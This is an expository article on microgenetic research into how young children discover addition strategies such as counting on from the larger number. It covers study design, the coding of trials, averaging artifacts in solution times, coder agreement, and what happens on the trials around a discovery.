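# Microgenetic studies of how children discover new problem-solving strategies

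## Addition strategies children use and the study of how new ones appear

A microgenetic study follows individual children closely while they are changing how they solve a problem. The researcher gives each child the same kind of problem many times over days or weeks and records how the child solves it each time. With luck, the record includes the child's first use of a new method and what came just before it. In the best-known case, simple addition, many children begin by counting out everything and later find a much shorter method without instruction.

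### Five ways to solve 2 + 5

A beginner adding 2 + 5 raises two fingers while counting "one, two", raises five more while counting "one, two, three, four, five", and then counts all the raised fingers from one to seven, for a total of 14 counts. This procedure is called count-all, though Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, call it the sum strategy and other researchers call it modeling.

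In the shortcut sum, a child adding 2 + 5 counts "one, two" and then continues "three, four, five, six, seven" while putting up five more fingers. This takes 7 counts, half as many as when the child goes back to one. In counting on, the child says one of the numbers and counts up from it by the other. Starting from the first number, the child says "two" and then makes 5 counts. Starting from the larger number, the child says "five" and then counts only "six, seven". Counting on from the larger number is called the min strategy because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. In retrieval, the child recalls "seven" from memory without counting.

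| Strategy | Counts for 2 + 5 | Counts for 5 + 2 | Counts for *m* + *n* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count-all | 14 | 14 | 2(*m* + *n*) |
| Shortcut sum | 7 | 7 | *m* + *n* |
| Counting on from the first number | 5 | 2 | *n* |
| Min strategy | 2 | 2 | the smaller of *m* and *n* |
| Retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this literature, a strategy is a procedure for solving a problem. Researchers identify it by the child's steps, because different procedures can give the same answer. Some sums do not reveal which strategy a child is using. On 5 + 2, a child who always starts from the first number and a child who starts from the larger one both count up from 5. Only a sum with the smaller number first, such as 2 + 5, distinguishes them. Some papers treat the two as one strategy. *Materials count*, a study of how teaching materials affect young children's addition, defines "count-on" as counting up from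 either number and illustrates it with 4 + 3, where both versions start from 4. It also lists decomposition, in which a child turns 4 + 7 into 4 + 6 and one more.

A component is a step or skill that a strategy needs and that a child can learn, or a researcher can measure, separately. Jones and VanLehn break the move from count-all to the min strategy into three independent changes:

1. The child stops building a set of fingers for one of the numbers and just says the number.
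2. The child lets size decide which number gets this easier treatment.
3. The child counts out the other number and the running total together, where count-all finishes both sets before the total begins.

These changes save different amounts of counting on 2 + 5. Merging the second number with the running total gives the shortcut sum and cuts the counts from 14 to 7. Saying "two" without counting it out cuts them to 5, and starting from the larger number cuts them to 2. But starting from the larger number saves no counting by itself, because a child who uses the shortcut sum and begins with the five still counts to seven. Some of the children Siegler and Jenkins studied in 1989 did reorder the numbers this way, so a theory that children adopt each change because it saves effort needs another reason for this one.

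The underlying skills also develop at different times. Resnick (1984) reports in *A Developmental Theory of Number Understanding*, a review of research on early arithmetic, that by age five or earlier children can say which of two small numbers is larger. They have trouble for some time starting a count from any number other than one. A child may therefore be able to choose the larger number well before being able to count on from it.

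### Why addition became the standard case

Jones and VanLehn call the shift from count-all to the min strategy an "ideal domain" for studying discovery as it naturally occurs. Their main reason is that schools taught count-all, while children seemed to work out the min strategy for themselves. Resnick makes the same observation about most school programs, and adds that some children worked it out despite rules against counting aloud or on fingers. The shift is also practical to study because researchers can see or hear much of the procedure as children count on their fingers or aloud.

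Count-all, the strategy children start from, is also well documented. In the first experiment of *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners*, 197 of 328 children used their fingers without prompting, and the great majority of them used count-all. The children who used their fingers got 84.1% of the sums right, against 38.1% for those who did not. Count-all is slow, but it usually works, so it is less obvious why children would abandon it.

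The first strong evidence that children do abandon it came from timing. *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts* set five counting models against the performance of first graders. In 1972 Groen and Parkman fitted a family of such models to solution times. Each model, as Resnick explains, assumes a counter in the head that the child sets to some number and then moves up one step at a time, every step taking about equally long. If the counter starts at zero, solution time should grow with the sum of the two numbers. If it starts at the first number, time should grow with the second. If it starts at the larger, then

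time = *a* + *b* × (the smaller number),

where *b* is the time for one count and *a* covers everything else, such as hearing the problem and speaking the answer. This last model fitted the first graders' times. (Doubles such as 2 + 2 were an exception: children solved them too fast for counting.) So six- and seven-year-olds appeared to be using a procedure that most schools did not teach.

In "Can Preschool Children Invent Addition Algorithms?" (1977), Groen and Resnick studied the origin of the min strategy. According to Resnick, they taught preschool and kindergarten children to add by counting out both sets, then gave them practice sessions with no further instruction. After about 12 weeks of practice, half of the children had switched to the min strategy.

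Groen and Resnick controlled the practice so that pairs such as 7 + 3 and 3 + 7 never came one after the other. The switch therefore can't be explained by a child solving both in a row, noticing the same answer and concluding that the order doesn't matter. Resnick argues that the child also couldn't have been comparing a new answer with a remembered one, because a child who could already recall 7 + 3 would not need to count. She leaves open a weaker version of the explanation, in which a child could generalize from sums with a one in them, like 7 + 1 and 1 + 7, because these may go quickly enough for both answers to be in mind at once.

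When a child using count-all recounts all the fingers for 2 + 5, the first two counts repeat work already done on the first set. The min strategy removes this repetition, but Resnick points out that it also contains a step count-all lacks, deciding which number to start from. Cutting steps from count-all would not obviously produce this additional step.

The experiment is best read as showing that some young children who have learned only count-all from their instructors will come to use the min strategy. It is harder to say how often they do so entirely on their own, since parents and siblings may also teach them. *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, which followed young children for three years, found that modeling usually came first, then an intermediate finger strategy called "concrete counting-on", and then counting on itself. It notes that some of the children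 may have learned these strategies from explicit teaching. It also describes an attempt by Baroody to test whether learning count-all leads children to the later strategies. Baroody trained 17 children in count-all and got inconclusive results, possibly because the group was so small. *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, a recent preprint, still starts from the premise that children discover strategies without being taught them, and proposes a new explanation.

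A second weakness is in the timing evidence. Resnick, who counts her own experiment with Groen among the studies supporting the min model, warned that it is risky to infer from solution times alone that someone uses the strategy. Averaging can obscure a mix of strategies. Adults' times also rise with the smaller number, but by only about 20 milliseconds per unit, which seems too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults recall most answers and count only occasionally. If each counting step took 400 milliseconds, for example, and an adult counted on one trial in twenty, the average would rise by 20 milliseconds per unit.

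Children's data have a similar problem. Svenson and Broquist interviewed children after each timed trial, and the children reported counting up from the larger number on only about half of the problems. Siegler, the psychologist most closely associated with microgenetic work on addition, combined solution times with children's own reports of their strategies. He concluded that the min model fit the data well but was wrong as an account of how children consistently add. Many children use the min strategy alongside others, and fitting a single curve to a child's times hides the mixture.

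### From snapshots to the change itself

The proportion of children using the min strategy after 12 weeks does not show on which trial a given child first used it, or what that child had been doing a minute earlier. Comparisons between age groups are even less informative. Suppose most five-year-olds in a school count all and most seven-year-olds count on from the larger number. The group figures would look the same whether every child had switched in a single afternoon or spent a year drifting between the two strategies.

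Flynn, Pine and Lewis (2006), in *The microgenetic method*, describe such comparisons as snapshots of the events around a change. Studies that follow the same children for years have the same problem if the testing sessions are far apart. Both designs also usually treat differences between individuals as noise around a group average, though these differences may be the best information about how the change happens.

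Infrequent testing can give the wrong impression of whether children change suddenly or gradually. Schlagmüller and Schneider tested children aged 8 to 12 in nine sessions over 11 weeks, giving them 20 picture cards to study each time and recording whether they sorted the cards into categories such as animals and vehicles. Individual children jumped from random arrangement to nearly perfect sorting. Researchers had assumed that children get gradually better with age at organizing material they want to remember, but the smooth age trend presumably came from children jumping at different ages. Flynn and colleagues also cite abilities that psychologists thought appeared abruptly, but that repeated observation showed to change gradually and unevenly.

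Heinz Werner used the term "microgenesis" in the 1950s for a procedure that presented material repeatedly to the same participants to measure how they came to discriminate sounds. Decades earlier, in the Soviet Union, Lev Vygotsky had argued that understanding something requires studying all phases of its development. The microgenetic approach rose and fell in popularity until the 1980s, when developmental psychologists, including Kuhn and Phelps and then Siegler, took it up again. By 2006 researchers had used it to study arithmetic, memory, scientific understanding and how infants learn to move about.

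Siegler and Crowley (1991), in an earlier article also titled *The microgenetic method*, gave the definition that most later work follows. Under this definition, the researcher observes individual children throughout the period of change, makes observations frequently relative to the rate of change, and analyzes behavior intensively, trial by trial, to infer the processes that produced the change.

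The middle requirement, dense observation, is the easiest to underrate because it sets no fixed number of sessions. Weekly sessions may be ample for a change that takes three months but useless for one that takes an hour. Density also determines which strategies a study can find. Siegler and Crowley stress that the method can detect short-lived transitional strategies that other methods would miss. For example, a yearly test would miss the shortcut sum if a child used it for only three weeks between count-all and the min strategy. Siegler and Crowley concede that the method takes a lot of time and effort, which partly explains why microgenetic studies tend to have few children.

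### What the records have to settle

Flynn and colleagues report that Siegler later listed five aspects of change that a microgenetic record can describe: its path, its rate, its breadth across different tasks, its variability within and between children, and its source.

Discovery is necessarily sudden in one sense, because there is always a first trial on which a child is seen to use a given strategy. Researchers call this the discovery trial. Whether something was building up beforehand and how quickly the child adopts the strategy afterwards are separate questions.

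Jones and VanLehn note that in many theories of learning, learners acquire something new when they reach an impasse, a point at which no strategy they know lets them continue. Addition is an awkward case for these theories because a patient child can solve 2 + 5 every time with count-all, so it is not clear what failure would prompt the child to invent a new strategy.

The three changes that Jones and VanLehn separate could occur one at a time, producing intermediate strategies, or all at once. Children might also have the necessary skills long before they combine them. They would then pass a test of those skills while still counting everything.

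The most frequent finding of microgenetic research, according to Education for Thinking's *Microgenetic Method*, is that a person facing an unchanging task uses several strategies, and that the better ones become more frequent with time. This differs from the usual picture of discovery, in which the learner sees a better strategy and drops the old one. Siegler based his account of development, which he named overlapping waves, on this kind of coexistence between strategies. For example, a child who has just solved 2 + 5 in two counts may well use a strategy that takes fourteen counts on the next sum.

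## Designing the study and coding every trial

A child may change strategy from one sum to the next, so a researcher who wants to catch the first use of a new strategy has to identify the strategy used on every trial. The observations also have to begin before the child knows the new strategy. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a study of this kind that Siegler and Eric Jenkins, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, were still running. They pretested four- and five-year-olds and kept those who gave no sign of knowing the min strategy. Each child then got seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. The researchers videotaped the children working and, after each problem, asked how the child had solved it.

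### Choosing the children, the problems and the schedule

The children in such a study should already be able to add by counting everything, should not know the strategy of interest, and should be fairly close to discovering it. Siegler knew from earlier research that children usually acquire the min strategy at five or six, and that four-year-olds can learn it with a lot of addition practice, so four- and five-year-olds were a sensible choice.

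One clear use of the min strategy in the pretest shows that a child knows it, but a child who never uses it there may still know it. Suppose a child already uses it on one sum in twenty, at random. The chance that a pretest of *k* sums misses it is 0.95 to the power *k*, which is 60% for 10 sums and 36% for 20. The pretest would need 59 sums to bring the chance below 5%. A child whose knowledge is missed will then seem to discover the strategy soon after the study starts. In Siegler and Jenkins's study, some children first used the min strategy within five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. It is less certain that the early users discovered it during the study.

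Choosing better sums makes a short pretest more sensitive. Siegler had found that children use the min strategy most often when the smaller number is very small and the two numbers are far apart, so 2 + 9 is a better test than 4 + 5. But such sums may also prompt a child to discover the strategy, as sums of the same type with much larger numbers, such as 2 + 23, later seemed to do.

The sums used in the study itself have to let the researcher tell strategies apart. Sums with the smaller number first, such as 2 + 5, distinguish the two versions of counting on. If the researcher also wants to use solution times, the set should include sums on which the strategies would produce different patterns of times. For example, the min strategy takes two counts on both 2 + 3 and 2 + 7, while the shortcut sum strategy takes five counts on the first and nine on the second.

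The number of fingers a child has also limits the choice of sums. In *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot used a first set of ten sums in which neither number was above five, so that a child could show each number on one hand. In a second set of eight, the second number was always between six and nine, which makes it awkward to put up separate fingers for each number. Except in doubles such as 3 + 3, the smaller number always came first, so the researchers could have distinguished counting on from the smaller number from counting on from the larger, but they coded both as a single strategy. They gave the second set only to children who got at least eight of the first ten sums right, so the weaker adders never met the sums that make count-all most difficult. A comparison of strategy use between weaker and stronger children has to allow for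 this.

If a study repeats a handful of sums for weeks, a child who sees 2 + 5 every day may start recalling the answer before ever finding a shorter way to count. In Siegler's model of addition, each time a child states an answer, the link between that answer and that problem gets stronger, until the child can recall the answer without counting. A larger pool of sums delays this, but the mix has to stay about equally hard from week to week, or researchers could mistake the effect of easier or harder sums for a change in the child.

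The spacing of sessions depends on how fast the change is. Krenger and colleagues tested children every six months for three years, which gave them at most 126 sums per child across seven sessions. A week after one session, a child could begin counting on and use the strategy for almost six months before the researchers saw it. Their study is longitudinal but not microgenetic, and it is good at showing the usual order of strategies over a long period. *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition*, which studied how people reason about problems from physical and social domains, used an intermediate schedule of two individual sessions per participant each week for ten weeks, with each session lasting 30 to 45 minutes.

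Young children would not put up with sessions that long on simple addition. Flynn and colleagues warn that repeated testing bores participants, especially children, and that some may leave the study because of it. Seven sums a day is a light load by comparison. But even daily sessions leave most of the child's day unobserved, and a child may first try the new strategy between sessions. If a child is first seen using it on the opening sum of a session, that is therefore weaker evidence that the child discovered it on that trial than if the first observed use follows several count-all trials in the same session.

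Researchers also have to decide whether to tell children if their answers are right. Count-all usually works, so a child who hears "correct" learns nothing about whether a shorter method exists. Hearing "wrong" after a long and muddled count may give the child a reason to try something else. Feedback could therefore lead to more discoveries, but they would be poor evidence that children abandon a working strategy without prompting. Without feedback, a child can still notice that one way of counting takes less time. Smaller interventions matter too. When a child in the study by Krenger and colleagues claimed not to know an answer, the experimenter asked, "How could you know the answer?" This question mildly encourages the child to work out the sum, and a researcher should use the same words with every child.

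The last choice is whether to include a comparison group. Flynn and colleagues argue that microgenetic studies need one, because practice alone can improve performance and because children keep developing during the weeks of the study. The simplest comparison group is similar children who are tested only at the beginning and the end. If as many of them acquire the min strategy as in the practice group, the daily sessions probably did little to cause it. A group that practices sums in which the min strategy saves almost nothing, such as 5 + 6, would help to separate the effect of practicing addition from the effect of experiencing the strategy's advantage. Siegler and Jenkins gave daily practice to all the children they followed, so their study can show when each child first used the min strategy but not how many would have found it that month without the practice.

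### Video, reports and the rules for combining them

Video lets coders identify a child's strategy without relying on the child's memory or willingness to explain. The coder notes which number words the child says and which fingers the child raises, and in what order, between hearing the problem and giving the answer. Krenger and colleagues distinguished count-all, the shortcut sum and counting on by whether the child put up fingers for both numbers or only one, and whether the child counted without restarting. They coded a trial as "Other" if the gestures were too slight, the child hid his or her fingers, a crucial spoken cue was missing, or the procedure fitted none of the definitions.

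Rules like these fail when the child's strategy isn't visible. A child who sits still and says "seven" may have recalled the answer or counted silently. Asking the child can distinguish the two. In *Understanding arithmetic concepts*, a study with 16 addition and subtraction problems, the experimenter let each child use any strategy and then asked the child to describe it. Coders used both the visible behavior and the description to distinguish retrieval, decomposition, counting in the head and counting on fingers. They classified fewer than 1% of trials as guesses or strategies that the child could not report.

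Researchers should ask children how they solved each problem right after they answer. Children may lose count if they have to talk while counting, and if they have to explain ten sums at the end of a session, they will probably have forgotten most of them.

Reports and behavior can still conflict. Siegler describes children who claimed to have counted from one when they had audibly begun at the larger number. He treated the audible count as evidence of the strategy and the mistaken report as evidence that the child was unaware of doing anything new. This rule is sensible because a child counting from one can hardly start aloud at "six, seven" by accident, while a five-year-old can easily describe an earlier method instead of the one just used. The coder should still record both the behavior and the report, since the gap between using a strategy and being able to report it is also interesting.

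The following table applies these rules to 2 + 5.

| What the child does | What the child reports | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says "six, seven" aloud | "I started at five" | Min strategy |
| Says "six, seven" aloud | "I counted from one" | Min strategy, with a note that the child did not report it |
| Sits still and silent | "I started at five" | Min strategy, on the report alone |
| Sits still and silent | "I just knew it" | Retrieval, on the report alone |
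| Moves hidden fingers | "I don't know" | Unclassified |

The third row makes the discovery trial hardest to identify. A coder who accepts reports without supporting behavior may date the discovery too early for a child who has only learned what to say. Requiring an audible or visible count dates it too late if the child first uses the min strategy silently. Running the analysis under both rules shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice.

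Some researchers discard trials on which the signs of a child's strategy conflict. *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, a study of brain activity during subtraction and multiplication, kept only the trials on which children reported using the expected strategy, which was recall for small problems and calculation for large ones. This makes sense for comparing clean examples of two strategies, but it would be a serious mistake in a microgenetic study, because a child's first use of a strategy may well come on a trial where the signs conflict.

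Children's gestures sometimes carry information that a transcript of their words would miss. Flynn and colleagues describe research by Pine and colleagues on children learning about balance. About a third of the children talked about one feature of a problem while gesturing about another, and the researchers could code these mismatches reliably. The mismatches had been more common among children who later improved by watching someone else solve the problems.

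### Solution times and the danger of averaging

Solution time is the third source of evidence, and researchers on early addition long relied on it most, partly because they could learn so little from answers alone. *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* reports that its thirty first graders made too few errors for any systematic analysis. Researchers therefore inferred the min strategy from solution times.

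In 1987 Siegler tested that inference in "The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies". He timed kindergartners, first graders and second graders on simple sums and asked them how they had solved each one. When he averaged the times over all trials, as earlier researchers had done, he also found that solution time rose in a straight line with the smaller number. From these averages alone, he would have concluded that the children consistently counted on from the larger number.

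The children, by contrast, described five strategies, and most reported using at least three. They reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

Siegler then grouped the solution times by the strategy the child had reported. On the min trials, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in these times, a better fit than in the data as a whole or in earlier studies. On trials with each of the other strategies, it accounted for less than 40%, and other predictors did better.

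This comparison is also the best evidence that the children's reports were worth collecting. If the children had named strategies at random, each group of trials would have contained the same mixture of strategies, and the min model would have fitted every group about equally well. The times on the reported min trials also followed the smaller number closely, which is hard to explain if children simply guessed their strategy from how long the answer took. Saying "I just knew it" after a quick answer, for example, would separate fast trials from slow ones but would not easily produce this pattern.

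An invented example shows how an average can produce this illusion. Suppose a child solves four addition problems ten times each. Every problem adds up to nine, so the shortcut sum strategy always takes nine counts, which the child does in seven seconds. Retrieving the answer from memory takes two seconds. The child never uses the min strategy, but retrieves the answer more often when the smaller number is very small.

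| Sum | Retrieval trials (2 s) | Shortcut sum trials (7 s) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 s |
| 2 + 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 s |
| 3 + 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 s |
| 4 + 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 s |

The averages fit this equation exactly:

average time = 2 seconds + 1 second × (the smaller number).

The averages in the last column rise because the child recalls fewer answers as the smaller number grows. Plotted separately, the two strategies give flat lines at two and seven seconds. A researcher who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the child counts on from the larger number at one count per second. Collecting more data would not help, because a thousand trials with the same mixture of strategies would give the same averages.

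The real children used the min strategy on about a third of trials, so their case was less extreme. The same problem can occur with other tasks. Siegler followed up in 1989 with an article on subtraction titled "Hazards of Mental Chronometry". A later section covers a separate problem that arises from averaging over children who change at different times.

Solution times are more useful when the researcher knows which strategy the child used. In *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis*, Behrens, Kühn and Jäkel (2024) developed a way to estimate how long each mental step takes. They applied it to data that Hopkins and Bayliss had collected from 200 seventh graders, who each solved 36 single-digit sums and explained their method after each one. Behrens and colleagues used only the 1,786 correct trials on which the children reported counting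 on from the larger number, about a quarter of the total. On those trials the number of counts equals the smaller number, which leaves the time per count to be estimated.

The model gives child *i* an average time on trial *j* of

*b*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ × *x*ᵢⱼ,

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of counts, *a*ᵢ is the child's average time for one count, and *b*ᵢ covers everything else, such as reading the sum and saying the answer. This has the same form as the older min model. The new part is the treatment of variation. Each count takes a random amount of time, which Behrens and colleagues draw from a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that allows only positive values and has a long tail of slow ones. Adding up more random steps gives a more variable total, so the model expects times on 8 + 9 to be more scattered than times on 2 + 9. It is also hierarchical: it estimates every child's values together, so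 that a child with few trials borrows some information from the rest of the group. The method is Bayesian, and its results are ranges of plausible values for each quantity.

On average, a count took 0.434 seconds, with a plausible range of 0.379 to 0.493, and everything else took 1.724 seconds. The model's estimates also show why the time on one trial is weak evidence of the strategy. For a child with average values, solving 2 + 5 should take about 2.6 seconds with the min strategy, which needs two counts, and about 4.8 seconds with the shortcut sum, which needs seven. The standard deviations are about 1.1 and 1.6 seconds, so a time of 3.5 seconds could easily come from either strategy. Five-year-olds are slower than seventh graders and probably less regular, which would change these figures, but times on single trials would still vary a lot.

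Behrens and colleagues also extended the model to cases in which researchers don't know how many steps a person took or which of two strategies the person used. They tested this version on 46 people solving Sudoku puzzles. For each strategy, a simulation supplied the probabilities of different numbers of steps, and the statistical model estimated how often each person used each strategy. Allowing two strategies gave clearly better predictions than allowing one. But the two strategies often needed similar numbers of steps, and Behrens and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to say very precisely how much each contributed to a person's performance. A microgenetic study also needs to identify the trial on which a strategy first appeared, and an estimate of how often someone used the strategy doesn't provide that.

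Other statistical methods start from the pattern of a child's answers. *Detecting Strategies in Developmental Psychology* combines two older approaches of this type in a Bayesian model and tests it on simulated data and on decisions made by 210 children and adolescents. Answer patterns can be informative when different strategies lead to different choices, but they are less so in simple addition, where every strategy gives seven for 2 + 5 if carried out correctly. Solution times can still provide indirect evidence when both behavior and reports are missing. The study of inversion problems, for example, used a time limit to detect a shortcut that children could not yet describe.

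### Measuring agreement between coders

A written rule is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. To check this, researchers usually have a second coder watch the same videos independently and count how often the two choose the same code. In *Understanding arithmetic concepts*, two experimenters coded every video, agreed on 94%, and settled the rest by discussion.

Raw agreement can flatter the coders, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

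κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each code.

The fourth-grade study can be used to show how kappa is calculated, although it compares children's reports with problem size and has no second coder. The strategy was unknown on 32 trials, which are excluded here. As expected, children reported calculating on 1,080 large problems and recalling the answer on 1,076 small ones. They reported recalling the answer on 144 large problems and calculating on 148 small ones. Reports therefore matched problem size on 2,156 of 2,448 trials, or 88%. Half of the problems were large and about half of the reports were of calculation, so 50% of trials would match by chance. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.76.

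For the video coding by Krenger and colleagues, an independent rater coded 1,204 observations, 6.35% of the total. The two codings agreed on whether the child had used fingers in 98% of trials (kappa = 0.962) and on the exact strategy in 95% (kappa = 0.898). Based on the last two figures, chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the trials. The coders resolved their disagreements by discussion. The other 94% of observations had only one coder, and a second would presumably have chosen a different strategy code for about one in twenty of them.

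That much disagreement hardly matters for describing how 200 children's strategies change over three years, but it matters more for finding a discovery trial, because a single wrong code can move a child's discovery by weeks. High overall agreement may also hide disagreement about a rare strategy. Suppose one coder sees the min strategy on 2 trials out of 100 and the other never sees it. They agree on 98% of trials but on neither of the two that matter, and kappa is zero. A microgenetic study should therefore have two people independently check every possible first use, the trials just before it, and a random sample of the rest.

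### Objections to the method

Asking children to explain every answer may change how they add. Explaining can help children learn. Flynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Pine and Messer in which children watched an experimenter solve balance problems that they could not solve themselves, and some also tried to explain the solutions. Half of the children who only watched failed to improve, compared with 30% of those who also explained. The question in an addition study is less helpful because children describe their own method without seeing a better one. It also comes after the answer, so it could affect the strategy only on later trials. Some of Siegler and Jenkins's children began using the min strategy while still reporting that they counted from one, which suggests that they did not find it by putting it into words. A comparison group that practices without explaining would show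 how large the remaining effect is.

The daily practice may also cause the change that the researcher wants to observe. It probably does to some extent, given the evidence that four-year-olds can learn the min strategy with enough experience of addition. If practice only makes the discovery happen sooner, a microgenetic study can still show how it happens. It is a harder problem if intensive practice leads children along a path they would not otherwise take. Less frequent testing provides a partial check. Krenger and colleagues tested children seven times in three years, which is too few sessions to count as training. They still found that children typically moved from count-all through the shortcut sum to counting on, so that order, at least, does not depend on daily sessions.

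Small samples limit microgenetic studies much more for some questions than for others. Siegler reports that seven of the nine children in the study with Jenkins discovered the min strategy. With so few children, the true proportion among similar children could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%, so the study is nearly useless for estimating how many children make the discovery under these conditions. But it includes close to 1,900 trials, which can show in detail how a particular child changed. *Microgenetic Methods* (2022), a chapter in a handbook of the learning sciences, accepts that large samples are impractical and recommends understanding one setting thoroughly before generalizing to others. Siegler and Crowley argue that the information about change can more than justify the effort.

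According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, Siegler found four consistent results in about 50 microgenetic studies from a single decade. One is that learners often go back to older strategies for a while after discovering better ones. A result repeated across many small studies is more convincing than a result from one, especially when the studies cover different tasks. But because the studies share a method, any distortion from dense testing could appear in all of them.

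It is also uncertain how closely a few weeks of practice resemble ordinary development. *Microgenetic Study of Change* argues that the answer depends on several unresolved questions, including whether people can change in this way only during developmental transitions. The ten-week study of reasoning is relevant here because it gave community college adults and preadolescents the same program. Both groups came to use better strategies and progressed in a similar way, though the children improved less, so change under dense practice is evidently not confined to childhood. Critics could cite this to support the complaint, also recorded in Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method*, that the method blurs the line between learning and development. The complaint is weaker for the min strategy, because Siegler and Jenkins studied children at about the age when they ordinarily acquire it.

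A direct test would compare changes over weeks of practice with differences between age groups on the same task. Siegler and Svetina set out to do this in 2002 with matrix completion problems. According to the Lancaster page, changes in microgenetic studies appear comparable to those in slower longitudinal studies, but are expected to differ in how long they take. The number of sessions before a discovery therefore doesn't show how long it would take without the extra practice. A child who finds the min strategy after 20 days of practice might have taken many months with only the occasional sum at home.

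## What happens on the trials around a discovery

Siegler and Jenkins published their full results in 1989, in a book called *How Children Discover New Strategies*. It follows eight children aged four and five for about eleven weeks. All eight came to use the shortcut sum, and seven came to use the min strategy. (The preliminary report had counted nine children.)

Later accounts differ on the schedule. Jones and VanLehn describe weekly interviews of about 15 problems each. Siegler and Araya (2005), in Kail's *Advances in Child Development and Behavior*, describe roughly three sessions a week of seven problems each, which fits the approximately 30 sessions in the preliminary report. Siegler ran the study, so his version is more likely to be right. Both schedules give a similar amount of practice, since weekly interviews would give each child about 165 problems and Siegler and Araya report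 between 140 and 210. By their range, eight children would have produced between 1,120 and 1,680 trials, somewhat fewer than the preliminary figures implied.

*Two Plus Three Is Five* (Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland, 2014) points out that the children's school taught count-all. All the children could add this way and recall some answers. The pretest, which screened out children who knew the min strategy, used problems that favored that strategy. During the study, the experimenter told the children after each problem whether they were right and gave them a gold star if they were, so children who used count-all correctly still got stars.

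For the first seven weeks, neither number in a problem was above five. In week eight, Siegler and Jenkins introduced "challenge problems" such as 2 + 23, which children can't solve by counting out both numbers on their fingers. In the last three weeks, they mixed small problems, challenge problems and problems in between, such as 9 + 3.

The shortcut sum came first, often very early in the study, and most children found the min strategy shortly afterward. Hansen and colleagues note that some children were already starting to use the newer strategies when the study began, so the first recorded use of the shortcut sum is weak evidence of when a child discovered it. The first recorded use of the min strategy is better evidence because the pretest had checked for that strategy.

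### The first use of the min strategy

The book includes a transcript of a girl called Lauren using the min strategy on 6 + 3. After a long pause, she answered nine. The experimenter asked how she knew, and after several false starts, Lauren explained that seven was one, eight was two and nine was three. The experimenter then asked why she hadn't counted from one. Lauren said that you would then have to count all those numbers. When the experimenter asked how she knew she could leave them out, she said she didn't have to count them if she didn't want to.

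Lauren's explanation shows her keeping two counts at once, one for the running total and one for how much of the three she had added. She also gave a sensible reason for the new strategy, that it saves counting. But she said this only after the experimenter had brought up counting from one, so it is hard to tell whether she had it in mind when she solved the problem.

Other children reacted differently. One called her own solution a "smart answer", while others did not report the new strategy. A later section examines these omissions.

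Jones and VanLehn quote a list from Siegler and Jenkins's book of the problems on which children first used the min strategy: 2 + 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 24, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. Siegler and Jenkins found nothing notable that set these problems apart. Count-all would have worked on all of them except 1 + 24, because their answers fit on ten fingers.

Four of the six problems on the list begin with the larger number, and on these the min strategy looks the same as counting on from the first number. Only 2 + 5 and 1 + 24 could show on the discovery trial itself that the child had chosen the larger number. For the other four, the evidence has to come from later trials. Counting on from the first number was rare in the study. One child used it, on six trials, and only after finding the min strategy. Still, a child could have used it for a trial or two on problems like 4 + 1 without anyone being able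 to tell.

Siegler and Jenkins also found that children took longer than normal on the discovery trial and on the problems immediately before it. But the children's error rates did not suggest that these problems were particularly difficult for them. Children made discoveries after correct answers as well as after mistakes.

Some children had even solved the same problem correctly earlier in the study. This is the best evidence that they didn't need a new strategy to get the answer, because it comes from the same child on the same problem, not from different children on problems that might differ in difficulty. The old strategy might still have failed the second time, since a child can lose count on a problem they solved the week before, but the earlier success makes it unlikely that the child had no way to proceed.

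### Did getting stuck cause the discovery?

These results challenge a theory from work on how people learn procedures. In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven learning*, VanLehn proposes that learners who reach an impasse find a way around it and add that step to their procedure at the point where they got stuck. For example, a child who has learned to subtract column by column but has never had to borrow gets stuck on 42 − 17 when they reach 2 − 7. Whatever the child does next, whether asking a teacher or making up a rule, may become a permanent part of how they subtract.

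If the min strategy arose like this, children should first use it on problems that defeat their existing strategies, and failed or abandoned attempts should be common just before the discovery. We might also expect an improvising child to try some faulty procedures, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second. Siegler and Araya report that no child did this or used any other conceptually flawed strategy.

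Siegler and Jenkins introduced the challenge problems to test the theory more directly. Giles, Perfors and Mollica write in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery* that the problems were meant to push children to discover the min strategy by necessity. On 2 + 23, for example, count-all needs 25 fingers, while the min strategy needs only two counts.

Published accounts contradict one another on whether the challenge problems led children to discover the min strategy. In the preliminary report, Siegler wrote that the problems seemed to strongly promote discovery among children who had not yet found the strategy. Much later, Siegler and Araya wrote that the problems did not lead such children to discover it and that the children tended to give up. Jones and VanLehn say that no child first used the strategy on an impasse problem, although the list they quote includes 1 + 24.

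*Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems* (Grupe and Bray, 1997), a later study, helps to settle this last point. It reports that 71% of the first uses in Siegler and Jenkins's study were on problems with two small numbers, 14.5% on problems with one larger number, and 14.5% on challenge problems. With seven children, those percentages correspond to five, one and one. The quoted list has only six entries, five small-number problems and one challenge problem. The missing entry would then be a problem with one larger number, between six and nine, which fits Lauren's 6 + 3.

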